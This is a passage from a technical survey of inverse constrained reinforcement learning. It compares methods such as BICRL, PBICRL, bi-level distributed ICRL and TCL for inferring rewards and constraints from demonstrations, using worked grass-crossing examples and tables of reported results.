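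The learner doesn't know in advance which parts of a trajectory the unknown constraints affect. Chaubey and colleagues divide each trajectory into overlapping segments of three points and fit a separate cost to each, as if there were no unknown constraints. Unconstrained segments should give similar cost weights, so a statistical test identifies segments along an obstacle as outliers. They then fit a single cost to the other segments, fix it, and use a mixed-integer program to find box-shaped constraints that explain the outliers. The method gives a single estimate of the cost and of the constraints.

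They tested the method on eight simulated scenarios with one to three unknown obstacles and two to six demonstrations. To see what a wrong cost would do, they also ran the constraint search with the true weights slightly altered. The weights on position and velocity add up to 1, and each alteration raised one position weight and lowered the other by the same amount. Overlap is the area shared by the learned and true obstacles, divided by the area that either covers:

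| Cost used | Scenarios in which the search converged | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 8 of 8 | 0.994 |
| Altered by 0.001 | 4 or 6 of 8, depending on the direction | 0.74 or 0.87 |
| Altered by 0.01 | 3 of 8 in either direction | 0.49 or 0.24 |
| Altered by 0.02 | 1 of 8 | 0.24 |
| Learned weights | 8 of 8 | 0.994 |

An error of 0.001 in the cost was enough to make the search fail in some scenarios, which is a strong reason not to guess the cost by hand. A two-step method can also be fragile, because any error in the first step carries over to the second. The learned cost was almost perfect here, but the simulated demonstrators followed exactly the type of cost that the learner assumed. On one demonstration from a real robot arm, the outlier test also flagged segments that the constraint did not affect.

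The method assumes that the demonstrator has the same preferences everywhere. In the courtyard, someone who dislikes grass has an unusual cost only near the grass. The outlier test would flag that part of the walk, and the second step would then search for a forbidden box to explain it. The method therefore tends to infer a constraint from a local dislike. It also needs enough free segments, and there may be none if the demonstrator follows a wall for the whole walk.

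### Counterfactual KKT and approximate rewards

Zhang and colleagues propose Counterfactual KKT, which combines the KKT conditions with a neural network that represents the constraint. It doesn't need equations of motion, because a second network learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. Training penalises the constraint network for violating the conditions at individual time steps. When the researchers applied the conditions to whole trajectories, the calculations failed on two of their five simulated robot tasks and performance collapsed on the other three.

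The KKT conditions alone were too weak to identify the constraint, for much the same reason that a thin barrier could explain the paths around a solid obstacle. In a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot, the true constraint permitted 77% of a set of test moves. A network trained only on the KKT conditions permitted 99%, while one trained only on counterfactual trajectories, which would have had higher reward than the demonstrations, permitted none. A network trained on both permitted 68%.

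The proof that these higher-reward trajectories must break a constraint assumes that the demonstrator is globally optimal, the stronger assumption that Chou and colleagues avoided. The learner must also know the reward function to identify which trajectories would have had higher reward.

The stationarity equation is more sensitive to errors in the reward because it uses the reward's slope. In the corridor, a demonstrator at 3 metres with a target of 5 would gain 2 units of reward per metre by moving forward. Suppose a neural network approximates this reward with a small ripple of height 0.05 that repeats every 16 centimetres. The reward values are almost right, but the ripple changes the slope by up to 2, which can cancel the incentive to move forward and make the wall undetectable from this equation.

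The two reward networks that Zhang and colleagues compared, one matched only to the reward's values and the other to its slopes as well, differed in just this respect. Matching the slopes reduced violations on all five tasks, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average fell from 133.5 to 51.1. Violations are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, on which the robot broke the true constraint:

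| Task | Violations, values only | Violations, values and slopes | Reward earned, values only | Reward earned, values and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 7.1 | 2.3 | 1,177 | 1,177 |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 89.4 | 67.0 | 2,142 | 2,165 |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 65.1 | 37.3 | 342 | 277 |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 133.5 | 51.1 | 3,126 | 2,938 |
| Walker, speed limit | 138.0 | 100.2 | 676 | 447 |

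The extra safety came with a lower reward on three tasks. The results also varied widely between the ten training runs. On the Walker task, both averages had a standard deviation of about 76, so the improvement there is uncertain.

Both networks in this experiment learned from the true reward's values, and the better one also needed its true slopes, so the experiment is not joint inference. The drone's learner, by contrast, had to infer the cost weights from behaviour. Zhang and colleagues leave uncertainty about the reward to future work.

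## Sampling constraints and penalty sizes together

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), which samples from a posterior to get the probabilities that a consistent set lacks. BICRL samples which states are constrained and how large a penalty the demonstrator incurs for entering one. It doesn't sample the nominal reward, which the learner must already know.

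### How BICRL scores a candidate

A grid of 81 squares has 2⁸¹ possible sets of constrained squares, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so a learner can't put them all in a table. BICRL proposes one set and one penalty at a time, and works out how a noisy demonstrator would act if that proposal were true. As Liu and colleagues present it, the probability of an action is

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′)

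Q(s, a) is the nominal reward, plus the penalty if the action leads into a constrained state, plus the expected value of V at the next state. V accounts for the demonstrator's later choices being noisy too. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions gives the likelihood of the proposal.

Liu and colleagues write the penalty as a multiplier λ times the logarithm of an indicator. Taken literally, this is minus infinity for any forbidden move, however small λ is, so λ could not be inferred from the data. The penalty's size matters only if it is finite, so the examples below assume a finite penalty.

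Because BICRL's likelihood is built from single actions, it can learn from part of a trajectory or from unconnected state-action pairs. It also works when actions have random outcomes. However, the learner must solve the whole task again for every proposal. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has the same drawback, although *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the learner can usually start from the previous solution and adjust it in a few steps.

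Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. According to Liu and colleagues, the tests mainly used discrete states, because sampling a set of forbidden points from a continuous space is intractable. A hierarchical version of BICRL infers constraints in separate parts of the space and then combines them, which saves computation.

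Liu and colleagues describe VICRL, a variational method for continuous spaces that also assumes a known reward. It trains a neural network to output a probability distribution for how permissible each state-action pair is. This avoids sampling whole sets, but each pair gets its own distribution, so the method doesn't capture dependence between pairs.

### An indicator multiplied by a penalty

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, developed a successor called PBICRL, which learns from rankings of trajectories. It writes the reward as

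R(s) = (w_n + c ∘ w) · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The nominal weights w_n are known. For each feature, c contains a 1 if the feature is constrained and a 0 if it isn't, and w contains the penalty, normally a negative number. PBICRL samples c and w. BICRL has one penalty size for all constraints, whereas here each constraint can have its own.

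In this model, the demonstrator can break a constraint but incurs a penalty for it, and will do so fairly often if the gain is large enough.

The likelihood depends on c and w only through their product. When c is 0, the product is 0 for every w, so the posterior of w is the same as its prior. When c is 1 but w is tiny, the demonstrator behaves almost exactly as if c were 0.

In the patch of grass example, crossing saves two steps and β is 1. Suppose the demonstrator crosses on 44 of 50 trips, which is what the learner would expect with no penalty. The learner starts with even odds on c and thinks the penalty, if there is one, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 steps. After the 50 trips, the probability that c = 1 is 4.9%. Most penalties in that range would have kept the demonstrator off the grass far more often, and only those below about one step fit the data.

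That 4.9% depends heavily on the range of penalties that the learner considers:

| Largest penalty considered | Probability that c = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 34% |
| 10 steps | 4.9% |
| 100 steps | 0.5% |

A penalty of a third of a step fits about equally well in all three cases, but a wider range gives that penalty less prior probability. The probability a learner reports for a constraint therefore depends on what it assumed about penalties, and readers can't see that assumption if the learner reports only the probability.

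Liu and colleagues mention two ways to summarise BICRL's samples: the most probable combination, and the averages of c and w. Using separate averages is risky here. With penalties up to 10, the average w is 4.8 steps, because nearly all the samples have c = 0, which leaves w free to take any value. Multiplying this by the average c of 4.9% gives an expected penalty of 0.23 steps for crossing. Averaging the product of c and w gives the correct figure of 0.015 steps, about 15 times smaller.

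The indicator is needed because a smooth prior on w gives zero probability to any exact value, including zero, so a learner with only that prior could never conclude that a feature carries no penalty. The indicator gives that possibility some prior probability. Statisticians call this a *spike-and-slab* prior, where the spike is the probability at exactly zero and the slab is the spread of other values.

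### One step of the sampler

PBICRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the possible values and spend more time on the more probable ones. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a feature at random.
2. Either flip its indicator, or add a small random amount to its penalty.
3. Compute the likelihood of the data under the new values.
4. Accept the new values if their likelihood is at least as high as before. Otherwise accept them with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.

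Step 4 compares only likelihoods, which amounts to a flat prior on c and w. PBICRL samples a posterior but returns a single estimate, the most probable indicators and penalties.

Changing c and w separately can leave the sampler stuck. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the grass on 25 of 50 trips, which fits a penalty of 2 steps. While c is 0, the penalty has no effect on the likelihood, so the sampler accepts every change to it and w drifts at random. If w has drifted to −6 when the sampler tries to switch c on, the model would predict a crossing on only 2% of trips. That fits the data much worse than no penalty, so the sampler accepts the switch with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

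The sampler has a good chance of switching c on only once w has drifted back to about −4. In two of their tests, Papadimitriou and Brown change penalties by about 0.1 at a time, so the drift typically takes around 900 changes to w. Those tests have four features, and only one step in four changes a penalty, so 900 changes to w take about 14,000 steps. The penalty could also drift further away in the meantime.

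A deeper problem arises when penalties are unlimited, because a flat prior on w then makes the region with c = 0 infinitely large. Unless the data rule out c = 0 completely, the sampler will spend a smaller and smaller share of its time at c = 1 the longer it runs. Giving w a proper prior solves this. Drawing a new penalty from that prior whenever c is switched on would also help, for the same reason that Park and colleagues draw a segment's goal and constraint together.

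### Freeing the nominal weights

Everything so far relies on the nominal weights being known. PBICRL sets them to zero for the features that might be constraints, so it counts any aversion to those features as a constraint. If the learner doesn't know how the demonstrator feels about grass, the same feature appears in both parts of the reward. Write a for the demonstrator's taste, which is negative for someone who dislikes grass, and f for the size of a possible fine. Crossing then gains

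2 + a − c f

A demonstrator who crosses on half of all trips must gain nothing from crossing, so a − c f is −2. They may dislike the grass by 2 steps and face no fine, not mind the grass and face a fine of 2, or dislike it by 0.5 and face a fine of 1.5.

On a chart of taste against fine, the combinations with c = 1 lie on a straight line, and the posterior forms a ridge along it. With 50 trips, the ridge is narrow because the learner's estimate of the total is accurate to about 0.3 steps. With 5,000 trips, the estimate is accurate to about 0.03 steps and the ridge is narrower, but it is as long as before, like the L for the capped crossings.

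The probability of a fine also depends on the prior. Suppose dislikes and fines can each be anything from 0 to 10 steps, with even odds on c at the start. After 50 trips with 25 crossings, the probability of a fine is 17%. If dislikes and fines can only go up to 3 steps, the same data give a probability of 40%. A fine ends up less likely than no fine because it adds a second unknown number, and a wider range for that number puts more prior probability on values that don't fit the data.

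Some assumptions shorten the ridge, and others remove it. These are the fines that remain possible if the learner knows that the total is exactly −2:

| Assumption | Possible fines |
|---|---|
| Taste from −10 to 10, fines up to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Nobody likes walking on grass | 0 to 2 |
| Taste is between −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Either taste or a fine is at work, never both | 0 or 2 |
| Nobody likes grass, and any fine is at least 5 | 0 |

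The third assumption is the most useful if the learner can justify it. The evidence could come from walks recorded before there was any rule, like those Scobee and Sastry collected before placing their obstacle. The fourth assumption removes the ridge but leaves two points that the data can't separate. PBICRL goes further and keeps only the fine.

Minimum penalties are underused. If "constraint" refers to something serious, such as hitting a pedestrian, it is reasonable to exclude penalties as small as a tenth of the penalty for one step. A minimum also prevents a tiny penalty from counting as a constraint (c = 1). But if the true penalty is mild, the learner would have to misattribute it to the demonstrator's preferences.

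BICRL's single penalty size helps when several features are constrained. If the grass and a flower bed carry the same penalty but the demonstrator's dislike of each is unknown, the behaviour determines only the sum of dislike and penalty for each feature, which leaves one free number. Separate penalties would leave two.

A ridge can also appear when distinct features always occur together. If the only dark path in a town is also the only muddy one, a fine for using dark paths and a dislike of mud have the same effect on behaviour. Freeing *all* the nominal weights also leaves the overall scale of the reward undetermined. In the courtyard, the known reward of −1 per step fixes that scale.

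### Learning from ranked groups

PBICRL checks whether the proposed reward puts a fixed collection of trajectories in the right order. It doesn't have to predict how a demonstrator would act, so it doesn't need to solve the task at each step. An expert sorts the trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the learner treats each trajectory in a better group as preferable to each one in a worse group. With 60 trajectories in each of three groups, this gives 10,800 comparisons.

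For a trajectory ξ₁ from a better group and ξ₂ from a worse one, the likelihood of the ranking is

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = σ(β(R̄(ξ₁) − R̄(ξ₂)) − m)

R̄ is the average reward per state, and m is a *margin* that depends on the two groups. Without the margin, this is the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to infer rewards from comparisons. With a positive margin, the better trajectory's average reward must exceed the other's by more for the ranking to be likely. The likelihood of all the rankings is the product of the likelihoods for each pair.

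For example, one walk goes around the grass in six steps, and another takes four steps, one of them on the grass. Every step has a nominal reward of −1, so both walks average −1. If c = 1 and the penalty is 8, the second walk's average falls to −3. With β = 1, the probability of ranking the first walk higher is σ(2), or 88%, without a margin, and σ(−1), or 27%, with a margin of 3. With that margin, the penalty has to be 20 to bring the probability back to 88%. If c = 0, the probability is 50% without the margin and 5% with it, so the ranking favours a constraint in both cases.

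This calculation doesn't reflect the two steps saved, because averaging per state makes a long walk no worse than a short one. Papadimitriou and Brown take averages because trajectories differ in length. But when the only nominal reward is a negative reward for each step, averaging means the learner can't compare the penalty with the extra distance that people walk to avoid it.

The margins let the expert say how much worse one group is than another. Papadimitriou and Brown illustrate this with a 3-by-3 grid that has a good path, a bad path and a third that is slightly worse than the bad one. A ranking alone doesn't show that the first gap is much larger than the second, so the expert adds that it is about twice as large. The learner tries several sets of margins, infers the penalties for each, and keeps the margins whose penalties best reproduce that ratio.

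### What rankings add to safe demonstrations

Safe demonstrations provide little evidence about places that nobody has a reason to visit, such as an out-of-the-way corner. Ranked pairs of trajectories can provide that evidence. If two trajectories are equally good except that one passes through the corner, that one is twice as likely to be ranked lower under a severe penalty as under none. Ten independent rankings like this raise the odds of a severe penalty, relative to none, by a factor of about 1,000.

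Rankings also show which of two constraints is worse to violate. A demonstrator who avoids both a flower bed and a busy road gives little idea of how the two compare, but an expert who ranks trajectories through each of them shows directly which is worse. If good trajectories stop short of a line and bad ones cross it, the learner can also bound the line's position from both sides.

To get this extra information, someone has to produce the violations, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous on a real road. The comparisons also aren't independent. In the case above, the 10,800 comparisons come from 180 sorted trajectories, so putting one trajectory in the wrong group affects 120 comparisons. Multiplying all the probabilities as if the comparisons were independent makes the posterior too narrow.

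An expert who ranks the grass walk lower may know of a rule against it, or may simply dislike walking on grass. The size of the margin doesn't distinguish the two, because a strong dislike can also produce a large margin. The grass walk itself doesn't show that there is no ban, because someone made that trajectory to have it ranked. In the courtyard, a single crossing did show this, because the demonstrator chose to cross.

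Rankings are also poor at distinguishing a large penalty from a ban. Suppose there are 100 good walks and 100 bad ones, and every pair looks like the two walks above. With no margin, the 10,000 rankings have these likelihoods, where 1 means that a ranking is certain:

| Penalty | Probability of one ranking | Likelihood of all 10,000, relative to an infinite penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.993 | below 10⁻²⁸ |
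| 40 | 0.99995 | 0.64 |
| 80 | almost 1 | 0.99998 |

The rankings set a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. A margin of 3 raises the minimum by 12 steps, but the likelihood still levels off above that minimum. Telling the learner that one gap is four times another constrains the ratio between two penalties, but both could still be enormous. A ban would make the gap infinite, which an expert can't express as a multiple of another gap.

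So if some set of penalties puts every pair in the right order, scaling them all up by the same factor pushes the probability of the rankings toward 1, and a flat prior gives no finite best estimate. Any finite answer therefore depends partly on other choices, such as β, the sampler's starting point and how long it runs.

### Tests in four simulated environments

Papadimitriou and Brown took their demonstrations from simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the first environment, a point moved across a plane to a target and could pass through an orange or a red region. The true penalties were 10 for orange and 100 for red. The learner was given the other two weights, for closeness to the target and for time spent, and had to infer which of the four features carried a penalty.

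The baseline was Bayesian preference learning (BPL), which samples penalties in the same way but has no indicators. Given 60 trajectories in each of three groups, PBICRL identified the two constrained features, and its average penalties over five runs were close to the true ones. BPL also gave penalties to the two features that had none. The expert then said that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between good and bad, and adding margins based on this ratio brought PBICRL's estimates closer still. The expert was simulated and the ratio came from the true rewards, so a person would probably be less accurate.

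BPL's mistake on the time feature may come more from averaging than from the missing indicator. The feature is 1 until the point reaches the target and the episode ends, so its average is close to 1 for every trajectory. Its weight almost cancels from each comparison, so the rankings contain very little evidence about that weight.

The second environment, Fetch-Reach, used a simulated robot arm with penalties of 20 and 100 for two forbidden boxes. This time the expert said the gaps between neighbouring groups were about equal, and the tuned margins were between 1 and 2.5. On the project page, Papadimitriou and Brown show the arm's movements under the weights from each method. They describe the movements under PBICRL's weights as safer than those under the baseline's, but they don't give violation rates.

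The other two environments, HalfCheetah and Ant, tested whether PBICRL could find *where* a constraint begins. Each robot earned reward for running forwards and incurred a hidden penalty beyond a certain line: 50 beyond position 8 for HalfCheetah, and 100 beyond position 10 for Ant. PBICRL sampled the position of the line along with c and w. Papadimitriou and Brown compared it with ICL, the method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, which alternates between learning a policy and adjusting the constraint. The numbers below are the average squared errors in the line's position over five runs:

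| Method | Trajectories | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 200 good | 69.74 | 103.37 |
| PBICRL | 20 good, 20 bad | 50.68 | 0.78 |
| PBICRL | 50 good, 50 bad | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| PBICRL | 100 good, 100 bad | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| PBICRL | 200 good, 200 bad | 0.017 | 0.011 |

With 100 trajectories in each group, PBICRL typically placed the line less than half a unit from its true position. ICL was off by more than 8 units on HalfCheetah and 10 on Ant because it placed the line near the robots' starting positions.

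The comparison is better evidence of the value of labelled violations than of the difference between the two algorithms. Some of ICL's 200 "good" trajectories also crossed the line, but ICL received no labels showing which ones. PBICRL received 100 trajectories labelled as bad, and their positions alone narrow down the line's location considerably.

PBICRL was also faster, taking about 55 minutes per environment compared with roughly six hours for ICL. Papadimitriou and Brown describe it as an order of magnitude faster, although the times they report differ by a factor of six or seven.

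The large error on HalfCheetah with 20 trajectories per group has a standard deviation of 98.68, almost twice the average. Both figures are consistent with four of the five runs coming close and one missing the line by about 16 units. A stuck sampler could produce this result, as could a sample of trajectories that happened not to determine the line's position. Running several samplers from different starting points and comparing their results would help distinguish the two causes.

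## Estimating one reward and one constraint, or splitting a learned reward

When many pairs of rewards and constraints fit the demonstrations equally well, sampling them takes a long time. Many methods instead return a single pair. The choice among the pairs that fit then depends on something other than the demonstrations, which may be a starting guess, a step size or a list of features that the researchers wrote down beforehand.

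### One problem inside another

*Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) estimates a reward and a hard constraint together for a team of cooperating demonstrators. Several learners each see some of the demonstrations, and they share their estimates but keep the demonstrations private. The method is *bi-level*, meaning it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem adjusts the constraint, and the inner problem finds the best reward for each candidate constraint.

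A year later they reversed the order. In Liu and Zhu (2023), *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, the outer problem adjusts the reward and the inner problem finds the constraint that goes with it. The inner objective is

ω*(θ) = argmin over ω of { max over π of [ H(π) + J_θ(π) − ω · (μ(π) − μ̂) ] }

π is a policy, H(π) is its entropy (the bonus for varied choices) and J_θ(π) is its expected reward. The vector μ(π) lists how much of each cost feature the policy accumulates on average, and μ̂ lists how much the demonstrators accumulated. The weights ω are the learned costs. The minus sign reverses the paper's convention, so that a positive weight is a penalty. At the solution, the policy accumulates as much of each cost feature, on average, as the demonstrators did.

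The outer problem then picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely, which means minimising

L(θ) = − Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ, ω*(θ))

Both papers require the cost to be a weighted sum of known features. The 2022 paper requires the same of the reward, whereas the 2023 paper also allows other forms, such as a neural network.

### A unique constraint for every reward

Liu and Zhu prove that the inner problem has exactly one solution for each reward. The courtyard shows why linear costs help. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the grass on 75% of trips. Let g be the reward for crossing relative to the detour, and let ω be the penalty for crossing. The inner objective becomes

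G(ω) = log(1 + e^(g − ω)) + 0.75ω

Its slope is 0.75 − σ(g − ω), which is zero only when the predicted crossing rate is 75%. Its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted rate. This is the variance of the cost feature across trips, and it is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. The curve therefore bends upwards everywhere and has at most one minimum. If the cost were a nonlinear function of its parameters, the curve could bend both ways and have several local minima.

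There are two exceptions. If two cost features are identical, only the sum of their weights matters, so many pairs of weights tie. If the demonstrator never crosses, the term 0.75ω disappears and G keeps falling as ω grows, so no finite penalty minimizes G. An algorithm that stops after a fixed number of steps then returns a penalty that depends on the number of steps. The second exception matters because both papers study hard constraints, which the demonstrators never break.

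Uniqueness for each reward doesn't make the pair unique. In the courtyard, the inner problem always sets ω to g − 1.10, and the outer problem then has nothing to choose between:

| Reward for crossing, g | Inner solution, ω | Predicted crossing rate | Log-likelihood per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 75% | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 75% | −0.56 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 75% | −0.56 |

The outer objective is constant, so any initial reward is already a solution. With g = 0, the "cost" is negative and acts as a bonus for crossing. The inner problem allows this because it does not require the weights to be positive.

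The outer problem can still determine a reward if the reward and cost features are different enough. In the earlier courtyard with a paved alley and a 50% cap on crossing, the inner problem fixes the crossing rate at 50% if the reward depends only on steps saved and the cost only on crossing the grass. The outer problem then recovers the value of a step from the other two routes, and the penalty for crossing is 0.69. Adding "walks on grass" to the reward features makes the outer objective flat again in one direction, as the rank condition on features predicts.

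Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the bi-level problem still has infinitely many solutions. They add that the linear features in the 2022 paper make the lower-level constraint unique, which guarantees that the reward converges. The 2022 paper itself, however, puts the constraint at the upper level and fits the reward weights and a multiplier at the lower level. Under either arrangement, convergence means only that the algorithm settles on a solution.

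### Which pair the algorithm returns

The 2022 method solves the inner problem almost completely before each outer step. This is slow when new demonstrations keep arriving, so the 2023 method takes one small step on each problem in turn. In the courtyard, with exact averages in place of samples, the two steps are

g ← g − β_g (p − 0.75), ω ← ω + β_ω (p − 0.75)

where β_g and β_ω are the step sizes. If the model crosses too often, the learner lowers the reward and raises the penalty, and the step sizes determine how much of the correction goes to each. These are the results when the learner starts at g = 2 and ω = 0:

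| Update rule | Final g | Final ω | Predicted crossing rate if the penalty is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve for ω fully before changing g | 2.00 | 0.90 | 88% |
| Step for ω nine times as large | 1.91 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Equal steps | 1.55 | 0.45 | 82% |
| Step for g nine times as large | 1.19 | 0.09 | 77% |

All four pairs explain the demonstrations equally well. The top row matches the earlier capped demonstrator, whose true gap was 2, only because the learner happened to start there.

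This choice corresponds exactly to a prior. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives g and ω independent normal priors centred on their starting values, with variances in the ratio of the step sizes. It learns from the data that g − ω is 1.10, and the most probable pair with that difference is the one the small steps reach. Someone who tunes step sizes for speed is therefore also choosing how much to trust the initial reward relative to the initial constraint.

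The Bayesian learner would also report the uncertainty in its answer. With equal variances of 1, its estimate of g is 1.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and ω is always 1.10 less than g. Within one standard deviation of that estimate, it would predict that the demonstrator crosses on 70% to 91% of trips if the penalty were lifted. The bi-level method gives only a single figure, 82%.

### Good behaviour with a poor reward

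The main test in the 2022 paper uses the 9-by-9 grid from Scobee and Sastry, this time with three demonstrators who have to avoid obstacles and each other. Each action fails 20% of the time, and the combined task has more than 387 million state-action pairs. Four learners received 10, 20, 30 and 40 demonstrations. Liu and Zhu compared them with one learner that had all 100, and with two greedy methods that also had the true reward. The error in the last column is the distance between the learned and true reward weights, divided by the length of the true ones:

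| Method | Reward earned | False share of learned constraints | True constraints missed | Violation rate | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 2,003 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Four learners | 1,873 to 1,891 | 0% | 18% | 1.0% to 2.0% | 0.75 |
| One learner with all the data | 1,885 | 0% | 18% | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Greedy, maximum entropy | 1,162 | 18% | 24% | 1.0% | – |
| Greedy, for random outcomes | 1,777 | 9% | 12% | 5.7% | – |

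Without knowing the reward, the learners earned about 94% of the demonstrators' reward and seldom broke a constraint. But their reward weights were far off. The published error was 0.75, not much better than the error of 1 from setting every weight to zero. It could result from a reward that points in the right direction but is a quarter of the right size, which would do little harm in a new environment, or from one of the right size that points 44 degrees away, which could do a lot.

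The four learners' errors were all between 0.748 and 0.750. This agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because the method makes the learners average their estimates until they match. Liu and Zhu prove that the learners reach a consensus and approach a stationary point of the outer problem, where small changes no longer improve the objective. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that this point is the true constraint.

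In one test in the 2023 paper, two patrollers swap positions on a grid while avoiding obstacles. After 40 demonstrations, the learned policies succeeded about 96% of the time. The learner missed two constraints that would not have changed the patrollers' behaviour, and added three false ones. The false constraints made up for a wrong assumption about noise. Liu and Zhu explain that the patrollers acted optimally and never entered the three places these constraints ruled out, whereas the learner's noisier model predicted that they often would.

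Three other gradient-based methods in the same test learned somewhat different constraints and still succeeded on 96% to 98.5% of runs. According to Liu and Zhu, the differences don't affect behaviour, because they concern places that other constraints already block or that the demonstrators would hardly visit. Under a joint posterior, all of these constraint sets would remain plausible. The test doesn't measure reward error. Both papers also include a simulation in which people steered two drones, but the true reward there was unknown, so nobody could compare the learned reward with it.

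### Calling the residual a constraint

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, begin with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and separate the reward from the constraint afterwards. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), learns one total reward r that reproduces the demonstrations, and then writes it as

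r = r_p + r_c

The *task reward* r_p can use only features that the researchers have chosen as relevant to the task. The *residual* r_c is whatever remains, and TCL treats −r_c as the cost of a constraint. To give the task reward as large a share as possible, TCL picks the r_p whose policy π_p is closest to the policy π for the total reward:

minimise E[ D_KL( π_p(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the average is over the states π visits. In practice, Jang and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation and compares estimated action values.

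What counts as a preference depends on the list of task features. Suppose a demonstrator values each saved step at 1 and walking on grass at −3, and nobody has banned anything. On some trips they choose between two paved routes, one of which is two steps shorter and so worth 2 more. On others they can save two steps by crossing the grass, which is worth 2 − 3 = −1 compared with walking around it. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers both numbers from enough trips.

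If the list contains "steps saved" and "walks on grass", the task reward fits everything and the residual is zero. The dislike is then a preference, and there is no constraint. If the list contains only "steps saved", the task reward has to assign the same value to both shortcuts. The divergence is smallest when that value is the average of 2 and −1, weighted by how often each choice comes up:

| Task features | Share of trips with grass | Value of a step | Residual for crossing grass | Residual for the paved shortcut |
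|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps saved, walks on grass | Any | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps saved | 10% | 0.85 | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Steps saved | 50% | 0.25 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

With the shorter list, TCL assigns most or half of the dislike to the "constraint", although the demonstrator and the behaviour are the same. TCL would have produced the same table if the demonstrator had been indifferent to grass and had faced a fine worth 3 steps.

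In the bottom row, giving the task reward as large a share as possible also distorts it. The task reward absorbs part of the dislike, so a saved step appears to be worth a quarter of its true value. The residual then has to include a bonus for the paved shortcut, even though no constraint affects that choice. The distortion is small when most of the data come from choices that the constraint doesn't affect.

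In Bayesian terms, the feature list is a very confident prior that anything the listed features can express is a preference and anything else is a constraint. A less confident learner could give each of the two lists a probability of one half. Because both lists produce the same total reward, they have the same likelihood, and the probabilities would still be one half after any number of trips. In TCL, the researchers discard this uncertainty when they write the list.

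### Reusing the residual

TCL splits the learned reward so that the constraint can be reused with a different task. It adds the new task reward to the residual and sets the cost threshold to the highest cost anywhere in the demonstrations, so every demonstrated action counts as acceptable.

The threshold can cancel a preference or turn it into something close to a ban. The demonstrator with a dislike of 3 would cross the grass on 27% of the trips where it was possible, and so has a 96% chance of crossing at least once in ten such trips. A single crossing raises the threshold to the full cost of crossing, so the transferred constraint no longer limits crossing. Someone with a dislike of 20 would never cross in practice, so the threshold would stay low and rule out crossing in new places too, even where the shortcut saved 30 steps and this person would gladly take it.

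Jang and colleagues tested transfer in three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations for each:

| Task | Task features | True constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an object on a tray | Positions of the tray and the goal | The object tilts by at most 15° |
| Follow a wall | Distance to the goal | Distance from the wall stays between 0.1 and 0.15 |
| Wipe a curved surface | Distance to the goal | Contact force is at least 0.8 |

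In new environments, TCL had the lowest violation rate on every task and usually reached the goal. The tray test was the largest, with 6,000 environments and three kinds of object. TCL succeeded up to 89.1% of the time, and its largest lead over the next best method, ICRL, was 72%, though the paper doesn't specify whether that means percentage points. ICRL learns a neural-network constraint but needs the researchers to supply a task reward. It did well when the object and starting positions resembled the demonstrations, and much worse with new objects.

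A separate test on 100 simulated reaching tasks helps explain the gap. The researchers measured how strongly each method's learned constraint correlated with the true task reward. The correlation was close to zero for TCL but high for the other methods, whose constraints had absorbed part of the old goal and then interfered with the new one. TCL's constraint also had the highest correlation with the true constraint.

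This is good evidence that the split works when the feature list is right. In all three tasks, the list contained only positions or distances to a goal, while the constraint concerned tilt, the gap to a wall or force, so the listed features and the constraint could hardly overlap. None of the tests used a list that left out a preference or included a constrained feature. The researchers also ran TCL on a real robot arm. It learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one without large tilts, but they give no success rate.

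### When the constraint depends on history

Two of TCL's inventors used it as a baseline for a new method two years later, and it did badly. The new method, *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), learns rules about the order of events, such as "stay out of the blue areas until you have reached a green one". Each rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always" and "until". ILCL generates candidate rules with a genetic algorithm, trains a policy that satisfies the current best rule, and repeats. The task reward is known.

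They compared ILCL with five other methods on two navigation tasks, a wiping task and a task in which a gripper tilts a thin peg into a shallow hole. An episode counted as a violation if the robot broke the rule at any time step. In new environments, every baseline broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, except one hierarchical method on the wiping task. That method often got stuck at the start. ILCL had the lowest violation rates throughout, but still broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task, mostly by small amounts.

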